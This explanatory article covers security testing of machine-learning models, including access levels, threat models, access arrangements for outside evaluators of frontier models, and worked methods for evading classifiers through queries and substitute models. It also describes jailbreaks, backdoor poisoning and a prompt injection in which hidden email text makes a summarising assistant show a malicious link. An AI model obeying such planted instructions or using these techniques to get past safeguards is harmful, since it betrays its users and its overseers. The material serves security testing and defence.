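# Black-box and white-box security testing of machine-learning models and the reports it produces

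## What a security test of a machine-learning model is

A security test of a machine-learning model is an authorised attack on it. Testers, who may work for the developer or for an outside firm, try to make the model fail in ways that a hostile person could use. They then report what they managed to do, how serious it is and what the developer should fix. A pre-deployment test takes place before release, on the model in or close to the form people will use. The models fall into two broad classes. Predictive models sort or score things, as a spam filter does. Generative models produce text, images or other content, and the large language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind. Most industrial applications still used predictive models when Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues wrote *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and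 Technology (NIST) publishes.

The oldest source of the practice is penetration testing, in which specialists break into an organisation's computers with its permission. It dates back to the time-sharing machines of the 1960s. In the 1970s the US government and its contractors had "tiger teams" attack their own systems, and the attacks almost always succeeded. Later, finding and fixing one bug after another became a routine nicknamed "penetrate and patch", and McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020), in *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, warn that work on machine learning is slipping into it again. Research on attacking the models themselves has a separate history. Vassilev and colleagues recount that researchers showed in 2004 that altered emails could get past the simple classifiers in spam filters, and that in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way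 to compute alterations that fool neural networks. The term "red teaming" came from military war games by way of cybersecurity, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), and few people in AI knew it when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) uses the term to mean testing a system's safety and security "by methodically probing it as an adversary would". Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed cases and research and concluded that it remains unclear what the term covers and how it relates to the older practice in cybersecurity.

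### A trained model and what surrounds it

A trained model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Software first turns the input, such as a payment, a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers called features, and the model combines these with the weights to produce an output. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the model's outputs with known answers and adjusts the weights to reduce a measure of error. Any rule the model has for recognizing fraud, for example, is spread across the weights and depends on the examples in the training data, rather than being written down by a person.

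Suppose that a bank screens card payments with a model of the simplest sort. It has 100 features, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and it computes the score

s = w·x + b

where x is the list of features, w the list of weights and b a fixed offset. The expression w·x means: multiply each feature by its weight and add up the 100 products. Every weight is 0.1 in size, some positive and some negative, and the bank blocks a payment when s is above 0. A fraudster with a stolen card can influence 30 of the features, for instance those that depend on the amount, the hour and the choice of shop. The other 70 are out of reach. The division follows the assumptions in *FRAUD-RLA* (2025), a paper on attacks against card-fraud detection, where fraudsters cannot modify the fixed features of a card and do not know the aggregated features that also go into the evaluation of each payment.

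The gradient of a model is a list with one number for each feature, giving how much the score changes relative to a small change in that feature alone. For the bank's model, the gradient is w for every payment, so raising a feature with a weight of +0.1 by 0.05 raises the score by 0.005. In a neural network, the gradient varies from input to input, but calculating it still takes little compute if the weights are available.

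An attacker wants the gradient because it shows which way to push every feature at once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked out the effect for linear models like the bank's. If n features each move by a small amount ε in the helpful direction, and the weights have average size m, the score moves by ε × m × n. For the fraudster that makes ε × 0.1 × 30, or 3ε. Take a fraudulent payment with a score of 0.2, which the bank blocks. No single feature can rescue it, since moving one feature across its entire range changes the score by only 0.1. But if the fraudster shifts all 30 features by 0.067, each against the sign of its weight, the score drops just below 0 and the payment goes through. (This assumes that every feature has room to move: one that already stands at 0 cannot go lower.)

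Experiments on fraud models show the same pattern. In *Foe for Fraud* (2025), an attack targeted a logistic-regression model, which turns a linear score like the bank's into a probability. The attack got a fraudulent transaction classified as genuine by shifting its abstract features by about 2.2 each, while hardly changing the amount and time. However, those abstract features came from principal component analysis, which blends the original variables into new ones. A fraudster can choose an amount and a shop but can't set the blended variables directly. Vassilev and colleagues describe the same difficulty in cybersecurity, where an altered list of features may not match any program or network traffic that anyone could produce. This is why the bank's case is restricted to 30 features, and that restriction affects the result more than the choice of algorithm does.

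A model also needs other components before anyone can use it. McGraw and colleagues divide a generic machine-learning system into nine components, from raw data in the world through the datasets and the learning algorithm to the outputs, and the model is only one of them. For testing, the deployed system is the model together with the filters, tools, data sources and software through which people use it. At the bank, this includes the code that turns a payment into 100 features and the staff procedure for blocked payments. For a language model, it may include a filter on what users type, a store of company documents and a tool for sending email. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, an account of Microsoft's work since 2021, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) argue that attacks on a bare model may not work on the finished product, and that testers who ignore the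 other components will miss weaknesses that real attackers can exploit. One of their operations got private user data out of the system in several steps, none of which needed a gradient.

### What testers can see

How much testers can see varies a great deal, and there are standard names for the levels. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, took three of them from software testing and added a fourth:

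- Black-box access: testers can send inputs and see outputs, and nothing else. At the bank, they submit payments and learn which ones the model blocks.
- Grey-box access: testers also see some internal information, such as output probabilities. At the bank, they might see the score s.
- White-box access: testers can read the weights, the activations (the intermediate values that a network computes on the way to its output) and the gradients, and they can retrain the model. At the bank, they have w and b.
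- Outside-the-box access: testers see documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results.

The level of access determines which techniques testers can use. Definitions of black-box and white-box access differ slightly between authors. Vassilev and colleagues count attacks that rely on confidence scores as black-box and include the training data in what a white-box attacker knows, whereas Casper and colleagues do not count the data as part of white-box access. The label alone is therefore not a reliable guide to what testers could access, and Casper and colleagues conclude that properly interpreting an audit's result requires knowing what access the auditors had and which methods they used.

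### The threat model

Before attacking, testers decide which attacker to imitate. They describe that attacker in a threat model, which states who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can do. Vassilev and colleagues organize threat models by the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge.

The first three goals are traditional concerns of computer security. An attacker may want to stop other people from using a system (an attack on availability), make it work against its purpose (integrity), or obtain information about the training data or the model (privacy). For generative models, the taxonomy adds misuse, in which the attacker, often an ordinary user of the service, wants to get around the owner's restrictions on what the model will produce.

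Capabilities are what the attacker controls. They include the training data and its labels, the weights, the source code, the finished model's inputs and, the weakest of these, the ability to submit queries. An attacker of a generative model may also control resources, meaning the web pages or documents that the model takes in while it works. The fraudster at the bank wants to violate integrity and controls part of the input. Each attempted payment is also a query, answered with "blocked" or "passed".

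Research on attacks against image models generally looks for changes too small for a person to notice. *FRAUD-RLA* does not make imperceptibility part of the fraudster's goal, because investigators look only at the payments most likely to be fraudulent. The fraudster is limited by what he can change and what it costs him, so a tester who used the limits customary for photographs would be testing against the wrong attacker.

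Here, black-box and white-box are the two ends of a range describing how much the attacker knows, which may differ from how much the tester knows. Vassilev and colleagues concede that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but say the main reason to study them is to see how a system fares against the worst possible adversary. Evidence suggests that actual attackers use cruder methods. Among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, Apruzzese and colleagues found 100 that someone had altered to deceive it, by simple means such as cropping, masking and blurring. However, a page that fooled the detector completely would not have been marked as uncertain, so the sample may leave out the most skilful attacks.

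### Six kinds of abuse

An evasion attack changes an input so that a working model gives the wrong answer. The fraudster's 30 small shifts are one example, but evasion does not require mathematics. Vassilev and colleagues cite a New Jersey man who, according to US federal prosecutors, wore wigs to get fake driver's licences past the face-recognition service ID.me as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

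Poisoning happens while the model is learning. Gmail's spam filter learned continually from new mail, and around 2016 attackers sent it millions of emails to try to make it let later malicious messages through. A more selective form of poisoning plants a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger is present. In the first demonstration, in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into the class the researchers had chosen.

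In model extraction, the attacker copies a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it. Researchers have used extraction to recover one layer of commercial language models, along with an internal dimension that the developers had not published. Extraction is often a step towards another attack, since an attacker with a good copy can study it with white-box methods and apply the results to the original.

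Membership inference means working out from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data. Training reduces the model's error on the training records, so in the simplest method the attacker guesses that a record was among them if the model's error on it is unusually low. If the training data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, a correct guess reveals a patient's diagnosis.

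A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its safeguards should prevent. Safeguards are any measures meant to stop misuse, such as trained refusals or filters. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a model that accepts pictures and text. It usually refused requests for help with illegal activity in text, but often complied when the request was part of a picture.

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, causing the model to act against its user. This differs from a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises email. A scammer sends a message containing hidden instructions, and the assistant presents the user with a malicious link while summarising it. The attack exploits the design of language models, which receive data and instructions through the same channel.

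### What makes a report qualitative

A qualitative security report is a written account of findings, rated by judgement, often as high, medium or low. Each finding states who could do what, how, and how bad it would be. Microsoft's scheme, as Bullwinkel and colleagues describe it, records the system under test, the actor the testers imitate, the techniques and steps needed to repeat the attack, the weakness that made it possible, and the impact. The actor can be an attacker or an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident.

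For the bank, a tester might report that someone with a stolen card, who knew roughly how the bank computes its features, could get blocked payments through by changing the amount, the hour and the shop. The tester might add that payments with scores up to 0.2 needed shifts of no more than 7 per cent of each feature's range, and that the losses would continue until customers complained. Like most findings, this one includes numbers, but its rating still depends on someone's judgement of how easily a fraudster could learn about the features and how much money would be lost before customers complained.

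A benchmark score, by contrast, gives the share of a fixed set of test items that a model handles correctly. Anyone can repeat the measurement and compare one model with another, which is hard to do with two written reports. But it measures performance on ordinary inputs, while an attacker can choose inputs that make the model fail. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic-regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6 per cent on ordinary images and 99 per cent on images they had altered by the gradient method. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that benchmarks cover harms that people have already defined. To find out whether a new language model could run a telephone scam, they connected it to speech software and built the scam system themselves.

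A mathematical robustness guarantee, a proof that no change of a stated size can alter the model's answer, goes further than either kind of result, within narrow limits. The bank's model allows a simple proof. Shifts of at most 0.1 in 30 features lower the score by at most 0.3, so a payment that scores above 0.3 stays blocked whatever method the fraudster uses. Proofs for neural networks are much harder to obtain. One approach, randomised smoothing, takes the most likely answer under random noise and typically certifies only some of the inputs. Another, formal verification, needs heavy computation and scales poorly to large networks. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that modern cryptography often relies on, and that developers adopt many defences because they appear to work. A valid proof holds only for the changes it covers. The bank's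 guarantee fails if the fraudster can influence a thirty-first feature, and it offers no protection against someone who tampers with the training data.

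## Deciding what to test and what access testers get

Much of what a security test can find depends on decisions made before the first attack. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, divides the work into eight steps in *AI security testing*, part of a free online guide. Testers define the objectives and scope, study the system, identify threats and develop attack scenarios. They then run the attacks, assess the risks, plan the repairs and test again once the developer has made them.

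### From the objective to the stopping rule

For the bank's fraud model, the objective could be to find out whether someone with a stolen card can get payments past the model, and how much the bank would lose. The scope would exclude conventional penetration testing, which OWASP treats as a separate job. At the bank, that job would cover the login pages and the customer database. The scope would also exclude performance validation, in which the bank would check the model's answers on payments it already knows to be fraudulent or legitimate. A lasting change in those answers may be a sign of poisoning.

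Testers then need a description of the system. They would ask the bank for the source of the 70 features that a fraudster cannot reach, what a customer sees when a payment fails, how quickly staff review blocked payments, and whether the bank retrains the model on recent payments. If it does, anyone who can make payments can also influence the training data. For predictive models, OWASP names evasion, poisoning and theft of the model as the main threats.

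An attack scenario ties a threat to a particular attacker with particular means. The bank's scenarios might look like this (the numbers are invented):

- A thief with one stolen card gets five attempts before the bank cancels it, and learns only whether each payment passed.
- A ring with 200 stolen cards gets 1,000 attempts and uses the answers to build a copy of the model.
- A ring makes odd-looking purchases that nobody disputes, so that the retrained model will take the pattern for genuine.
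- A former employee has kept the weights and computes the necessary shifts directly.

The scenarios determine what access the testers need. Black-box access is enough to simulate the thief's five attempts. To test the scenario with purchases that nobody disputes, testers need a copy of the model that they can retrain and the bank's rules for labelling payments. White-box access is also useful for testing the thief scenario. With the model's weights, testers can immediately calculate how far the 30 features must move, and no thief can succeed by shifting every feature less than that, however many cards he has.

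OWASP's eight steps do not include a separate one for the rules of engagement, the written agreement on what testers may do. At the bank, the rules would settle whether the attacks run on a copy or on the live system, whose cards the testers use, what data they may keep, and whom they call if something goes wrong. If the bank retrains on recent payments, a live test would poison the model by adding the testers' fake payments to the training data. Someone has to mark those payments and remove them.

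The stopping rule sets when the test ends. The bank's test could end after ten working days or 1,000 attempts per scenario, whichever comes first, and stop immediately if it blocks a real customer's payment. It should not end at the first success, because one working attack shows little about the other scenarios. OWASP gives similar advice for testing agents (language models that carry out tasks with tools). It advises testers to set minimum coverage in advance, including which parts of the system they will test, how deeply and with how many inputs, and to report whatever they did not test as a finding.

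OWASP advises checking that an agent's controls work under normal conditions before attacking them, because otherwise testers can't tell a control that failed under attack from one that never worked. The bank would first confirm that its model blocks ordinary fraud. It should also decide before testing how much loss it will accept. In OWASP's procedure for prompt injection, a test counts as failed when the harm is too severe to accept given how likely the attack is, so people could dispute the verdict if the bank set its threshold after seeing the results.

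### Which techniques each level of access permits

Casper and colleagues made a table that matches testing techniques to levels of access. It includes the four levels introduced above and a fifth, "de facto" white-box access, in which testers can run any white-box procedure on the model indirectly but cannot copy its weights. The version below groups techniques with the same requirements.

| Techniques | What testers need | Black-box | Grey-box | De facto white-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
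|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test sets, manual attacks, transfer attacks, gradient-free attacks | Queries | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacks guided by output probabilities | Probabilities | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gradient-based and hybrid attacks | Gradients | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Latent-space attacks, mechanistic interpretability | Weights and activations | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
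| Fine-tuning | Ability to retrain | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Review of methods and data, complementary tests, use of source code | Documents, data and code | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Copying the weights | Unrestricted access | No | No | No | Yes | No |

In a transfer attack, testers develop an input on a model they have full access to and then try it on the target. A gradient-free attack searches by trial and error, and a hybrid attack uses the result of one method as the starting point for another. Latent-space attacks alter the activations inside the network instead of the input. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the network's internal computations do. Fine-tuning trains a finished model a little further on new examples, which can bring out abilities that earlier training had suppressed.

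Each level of access from black-box to white-box includes everything the previous level allowed and adds something. Outside-the-box access, which gives testers documents, is separate from these levels. Documents alone don't let testers query a model, but testers can learn from them which tests the developer has already run, which they can't learn from the weights. They can then choose tests that fill the gaps. Documents also save time. The developer can take weeks or months to find the right settings for fine-tuning a large model, and testers who receive those settings don't need to start again.

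De facto (indirect) and full white-box access differ in only one row of the table, the copying of the weights, which is the risk that worries developers most. If the table is right and indirect access works, developers could permit every technique in it and still keep the weights to themselves. The section on white-box tests discusses whether testers need that much access.

### Access, information and time

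*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) covers outside testing of the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks. It treats model access, information and time as three separate things that a developer grants, because access to the model is of little use to testers who have three days and no documentation.

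They sort information into four kinds: training data, the configuration of the deployed system, the developer's own evaluations, and its safety measures. For each kind, they describe minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure. For the developer's evaluations, minimal disclosure can be a bare assurance. For example, OpenAI told METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Under comprehensive disclosure, testers would get the full reports and the transcripts of the company's own attacks.

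From these ingredients Charnock and colleagues build three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes the one before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries; reasoning traces; versions from different points in training; a version without trained refusals; filters on or off | Adds fine-tuning on the testers' own data, output probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, and the filters' responses | Adds activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective, and direct inspection of the filters |
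| Information | Instructions and tools given to the model; topics in the training data; the list, design and performance of safeguards; assurances about internal tests | Adds detailed configuration and a description of how the developer ran its tests | Adds full internal reports, a breakdown of the training data, and filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
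| Suggested for | Minor updates or low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, where release depends on the result |

The boundaries between access levels are not always clear. Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 as leaving testers too little time to repeat tests or design new ones, yet AL1 and AL2 have the same minimum of 20 business days. The two papers also define grey-box access differently. Charnock and colleagues include fine-tuning and viewing activations in it, whereas the table by Casper and colleagues reserves fine-tuning for white-box access. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that there are many degrees of grey-box access.

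Testers can partly make up for a shortage of one resource, such as access, with more of another, such as queries. Suppose a model gives a certain one-word dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries. Testers who see only outputs need about 1,000 queries to see it once, and many more to estimate how often it occurs. Testers who see output probabilities can read its probability after a single query. But this substitution has limits. According to Charnock and colleagues, a backdoor is very hard to find through queries even with the full dataset, and testers with deeper access usually need more time to use it.

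They consider AL2, but not AL3, clearly within reach for today's developers. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model. They relied on public documents to describe current practice, so they may have missed private arrangements.

### Test versions with safeguards removed

A language model may fail to answer a dangerous question because it lacks the knowledge, because its training taught it to refuse, or because a filter stopped the question or the answer. Testers who query the finished product often can't tell which. Developers can help by giving testers special versions of the model.

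A "helpful-only" model has not been trained to refuse requests, so if it fails to plan a cyberattack, refusal is unlikely to be the cause. But testing it doesn't show how hard it would be for a member of the public to get the same help from the model on sale. The two models also have different weights, so a jailbreak that works on one may not work on the other.

Testers can measure the model's own resistance by switching off the filters and keeping the trained refusals. The result applies if the filters fail, but it doesn't account for what they would have caught. Testers can also attack a filter by itself, which measures what gets through but not whether the model would then have produced anything useful. Testers may see only inputs and outputs in all these cases, so the term "black-box" doesn't identify which version they tested.

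Governments routinely use such versions. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) says that developers often give it models with reduced or removed safeguards so that it can assess risks to national security. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) switched off the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and tested it in a simulated company network with strong defences. The model took control of the research domain in every completed run, at a median cost of $168. This is strong evidence of what the model could do in that network, but it doesn't show how much of that capability a paying customer could obtain. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI said that the public version has stricter safeguards against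 high-risk cyber requests. AISI also did not measure how much the models it tested could help a human attacker.

OWASP recommends the opposite for prompt injection. Testers should send attacks through the same interface as real users, with the production filters, tools, permissions and settings, because the deployed system is what its owner has to defend. For agents, OWASP also tells testers to check the software that enforces permissions separately, by sending it forged tool requests directly instead of through the model. Otherwise, if the model refuses a bad request, testers may not notice that nothing else would have stopped it.

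The two kinds of test work best in sequence. If a model with its safeguards switched off cannot do the dangerous task, its filters matter little for that task. If it can, the safeguards are the only protection, and testers need details about them. Charnock and colleagues, drawing on Anthropic's September 2025 account and a similar one from OpenAI, list what the companies gave government testers in both countries: several versions of the filters, descriptions of the safeguards' architecture, known vulnerabilities, details of the content policy, and the filters' scores for each attempt.

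Scores show testers how close a blocked attempt came to getting past the filter, which they can't learn from a "blocked" result alone. A list of known vulnerabilities keeps testers from spending days rediscovering them, and comparing several versions of a filter shows whether a change has improved it. The evidence that this access helped comes mainly from the companies that granted it.

### Giving deep access without losing the weights

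Developers have good reason to protect a model's weights, since anyone who copies them has the model. Casper and colleagues describe technical, physical and legal ways to do this.

The technical way to give testers access is a research interface. Testers send a procedure to the developer's servers, which run it on the model and return only the results. OpenAI has offered a limited form of this by letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 remotely. In a more flexible design, testers receive a mock model and mock data, write and debug their tests on those, and then submit the tests to run on the real model and data.

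Hiding a model's weights does not protect them if testers can work them out from the results. Suppose that an interface to the bank's model conceals w but reports how much each feature contributed to the score. The testers chose the feature values, so they can divide each contribution by the corresponding value to recover the weight. Requesting the gradient would be quicker, because in a linear model the gradient is w. Recovering a neural network's weights is less direct, but Casper and colleagues warn that someone may be able to reconstruct them from the products of weights and activations. Sharing a small subset of the weights themselves, however, is unlikely to do much harm. Casper and colleagues conclude that the developer needs a way to object to particular requests, and that someone has to rule on the objections.

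The physical way is to have testers work in a secure room at the developer's premises, where they have unrestricted access to the weights but cannot take them out. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. On-site work is more flexible than an interface, but it costs more and limits who can take part. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests showing the most sensitive material on site to only some members of an auditing team, under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

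Contracts cover risks that software and physical security cannot. Financial auditors regularly see their clients' secrets under confidentiality clauses, fixed terms of engagement and laws against conflicts of interest. Charnock and colleagues also propose standard computer security precautions, such as accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each tester's task requires, and logs of every file opened.

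Some risk remains under all of these arrangements. Penalties in a contract cannot undo a leak, and Casper and colleagues are unsure whether developers could hold visiting auditors to the rules as firmly as their own employees without outside legal backing. Whatever interface they use, testers learn things such as which tricks defeat a filter, and those who work for several developers may carry this knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues say a dishonest evaluator could also use a helpful-only model for a real cyberattack. Newer methods that keep both the model and the tests confidential might reduce the risk. CAISI began working on such methods with the non-profit OpenMined in March 2026, according to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Charnock and colleagues say these tools must become more efficient before developers can rely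 on them at scale.

Casper and colleagues argue that, with proper safeguards, auditors need not pose a greater risk than employees. Employees may even pose more risk in one respect, because developers regularly try to hire each other's researchers.

### What developers grant in practice

Current practice falls well short of these proposals. Brundage and colleagues report that when developers do let outsiders see non-public information, they usually do so under individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

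Developers often give testers little time. Charnock and colleagues write that Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, though elsewhere they say one week. They argue that testers given one to three weeks can often find only the obvious weaknesses. With a longer window, however, the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one tested.

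Under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, developers that sign should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. For most evaluations, at least 20 business days counts as appropriate, about four times what the testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had. The Code is much vaguer about model access, where "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues designed AL1, AL2 and AL3 to match those three standards, but they concede that others may read the Code differently.

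In the United States, access rests on voluntary agreements. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to evaluate models before release, in classified settings if necessary. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements and that CAISI still had no permanent basis in law. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not check what developers or testers were expected to do under the framework.

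Britain's access to new models turned out to depend on the US government. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. The request concerned models that the companies launched on 22 September. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic had already withheld the latest version of its Mythos model from AISI without giving a reason.

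The dispute was short. According to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the US government had dropped the request. The next day the UK government said AISI would keep testing models before release. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) quotes the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who was "very confident" of access to the latest models but said that a country relying on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

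OpenAI, at least, has since shared a new model. It said in December that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. That statement doesn't cover Anthropic's models. The independence of the American testers has also come into question. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre, apparently CAISI under a new name, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

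## Black-box tests that work through queries alone

Testers can do a good deal without deep access to a model. They send an input, read the answer and use it to choose the next input. Each such exchange is a query. The answer may be a score or only a label, such as "allow" or "block", and this difference can change the number of queries an attack needs a hundredfold. Since "black-box" can cover both, a report should specify which kind of answer the testers received.

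Published attacks on predictive models fall into four groups. Testers can estimate the gradient from the model's scores, search along its decision boundary using labels, prepare the attack on a substitute model, or try to recover the model itself or facts about its training data.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

The tester starts with an input that the model classifies correctly, such as a fraudulent payment that the bank blocks, and a limit on how far each feature may move. The weights are out of sight, but the tester can nudge feature i by a small amount h and compare two scores:

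gradient for feature i ≈ (s(x + h·eᵢ) − s(x)) / h

Here x is the original payment and eᵢ is a list with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere, so x + h·eᵢ is the same payment with only feature i raised, by h. If raising a feature by 0.05 lifts the bank's score from 0.200 to 0.205, the estimate is 0.005 / 0.05 = 0.1, which is that feature's weight. After doing this for every feature, the tester moves them all one step in the direction that helps fool the model, pulls back any that have passed the limit, and repeats from the new point. The attack succeeds when the altered input fools the model and fails if the queries run out first.

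One round is enough for the bank's model, because its gradient is the same for every payment. In a neural network the gradient changes from point to point, so the tester has to estimate it again after each step. A photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, consists of about 150,000 numbers, so nudging them one at a time takes about 150,000 queries for a single estimate.

The usual remedy is to nudge all the features at once in a random direction u. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) gives the estimate as

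g = ((f(x + μu) − f(x)) / μ) · u

where f is the quantity that the attacker wants to lower and μ is the size of the nudge. One such estimate is crude, but the average over many random directions points roughly the right way, and a rough direction is often good enough. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used random directions in opposite pairs and reported needing 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier methods of estimating gradients. They attacked an image classifier on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with no pixel value allowed to move by more than 0.05. The attacks were targeted, meaning that the classifier had to give one particular wrong answer chosen in advance. They succeeded on 99.2 per cent of the pictures, with a median of 11,550 queries.

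Some attacks use no gradient. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes random search, in which the attacker tries a random change and keeps it if the score of the correct class falls.

All of these methods depend on seeing small differences between scores. If the bank rounded its scores to two decimal places, the rise from 0.200 to 0.205 might disappear. The tester could use a larger nudge, but this would make the estimate less accurate in a neural network, though not in a linear model. Even so, *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes score-based attacks as generally stronger than label-based attacks and harder to defend against.

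### Searching along the boundary

When the service returns only labels, most small nudges change nothing that the tester can see. The informative inputs are those at the decision boundary, where the answer switches from one label to another. The tester pushes the original input in some direction until the label changes, then halves the interval again and again to find where the change occurs. This halving is called bisection. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, write the distance found this way as

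g(v) = min{ r > 0 : F(x + r·v) ≠ y }

where v is the direction, F(x) the label that the model returns and y the correct label. The attack then looks for a direction with a shorter distance.

One efficient version considers only directions in which every feature moves up or down by the same amount. The blocked payment has a score of 0.2 and 30 changeable features. Suppose the tester's first guess moves 20 features the right way and 10 the wrong way. A shift of size r then lowers the score by 0.1 × r × (20 − 10), so the payment passes at a distance of r = 0.2. The tester then reverses a block of five features. If four of them had been wrong, 23 are now right and 7 wrong, and the distance falls to 0.125. The tester keeps this change, but undoes any reversal that lengthens the distance. With all 30 right, the distance is 0.067, and the shift is the same one that someone with the weights would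 compute.

When a block holds about as many right directions as wrong ones, reversing it gains almost nothing, so the tester has to split it into smaller blocks and test each one. A poor starting direction slows the search for the same reason. Liu and colleagues reduce both problems by using the image's frequency patterns to choose the first direction and the blocks. They also cite earlier experiments in which attacks succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time with the right direction for only the most influential 20 to 30 per cent of features.

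The comparison used 200 ImageNet pictures and a standard neural network, ResNet-50. The attacks could shift each pixel by at most 5 per cent of its range. They were untargeted, so any wrong label counted as a success. HopSkipJump and RayS date from 2020, and ADBA is the strongest of the earlier methods.

| Queries allowed per picture | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
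| 50 | 6% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55% |
| 100 | 15% | 25% | 49.5% | 66% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |

Commercial image-labelling services did no better when Liu and colleagues attacked those of Google, Tencent, Baidu and Imagga under the same limit on shifts. Their method succeeded on 100 per cent of pictures at Google and Imagga, 90 per cent at Baidu and 75 per cent at Tencent, and the successful attacks took about 20 queries on average. However, this is a weak test, because any change of label counted as a success, even from one breed of dog to a similar one. Models trained on altered images were harder to fool. On one such ImageNet model, the best success rate within 1,000 queries was 50.5 per cent.

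Targeted attacks are much harder when the model returns only labels. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues replaced the missing score with a count of how often the model still returned the desired label after they added random noise to the input. Each count took many queries. The attack succeeded on 90 per cent of 100 pictures with a median of 2.7 million queries, over 200 times as many as with scores.

### Preparing the attack on a substitute

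In a transfer attack, the tester develops inputs that fool a substitute model they own, then tries them on the target. Inputs that fool one model often fool another trained for the same task, because the two tend to have similar decision boundaries. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) showed how to build the substitute without the target's training data or scores.

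The attacker collects a few typical inputs, for instance ten images of each handwritten digit, and asks the target to label them. The attacker then trains a substitute model on these examples, but it performs poorly at first. To improve it, the attacker uses its gradients to shift a copy of every example in the direction that changes the substitute's answer fastest, and sends the copies to the target for labelling. The attacker repeats the training and shifting for several rounds. Each round doubles the collection, so 100 images become 800 after three. Finally, the attacker uses the substitute's exact gradients to compute altered inputs and sends those to the target.

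Papernot and colleagues tried this on models they had trained in their own accounts on three commercial services. The model at MetaMind misclassified 84.24 per cent of the altered inputs, the one at Google 88.94 per cent and the one at Amazon 96.19 per cent. For the Google and Amazon models, the attackers asked for labels on only 800 inputs, according to *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016).

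A tester who already has a suitable substitute model may need to send the target only one query, the attack itself. Cancelling a card after five attempts therefore does little to stop a thief who has prepared the payment on another fraud model. A transfer attack is the natural test for the scenario with one stolen card.

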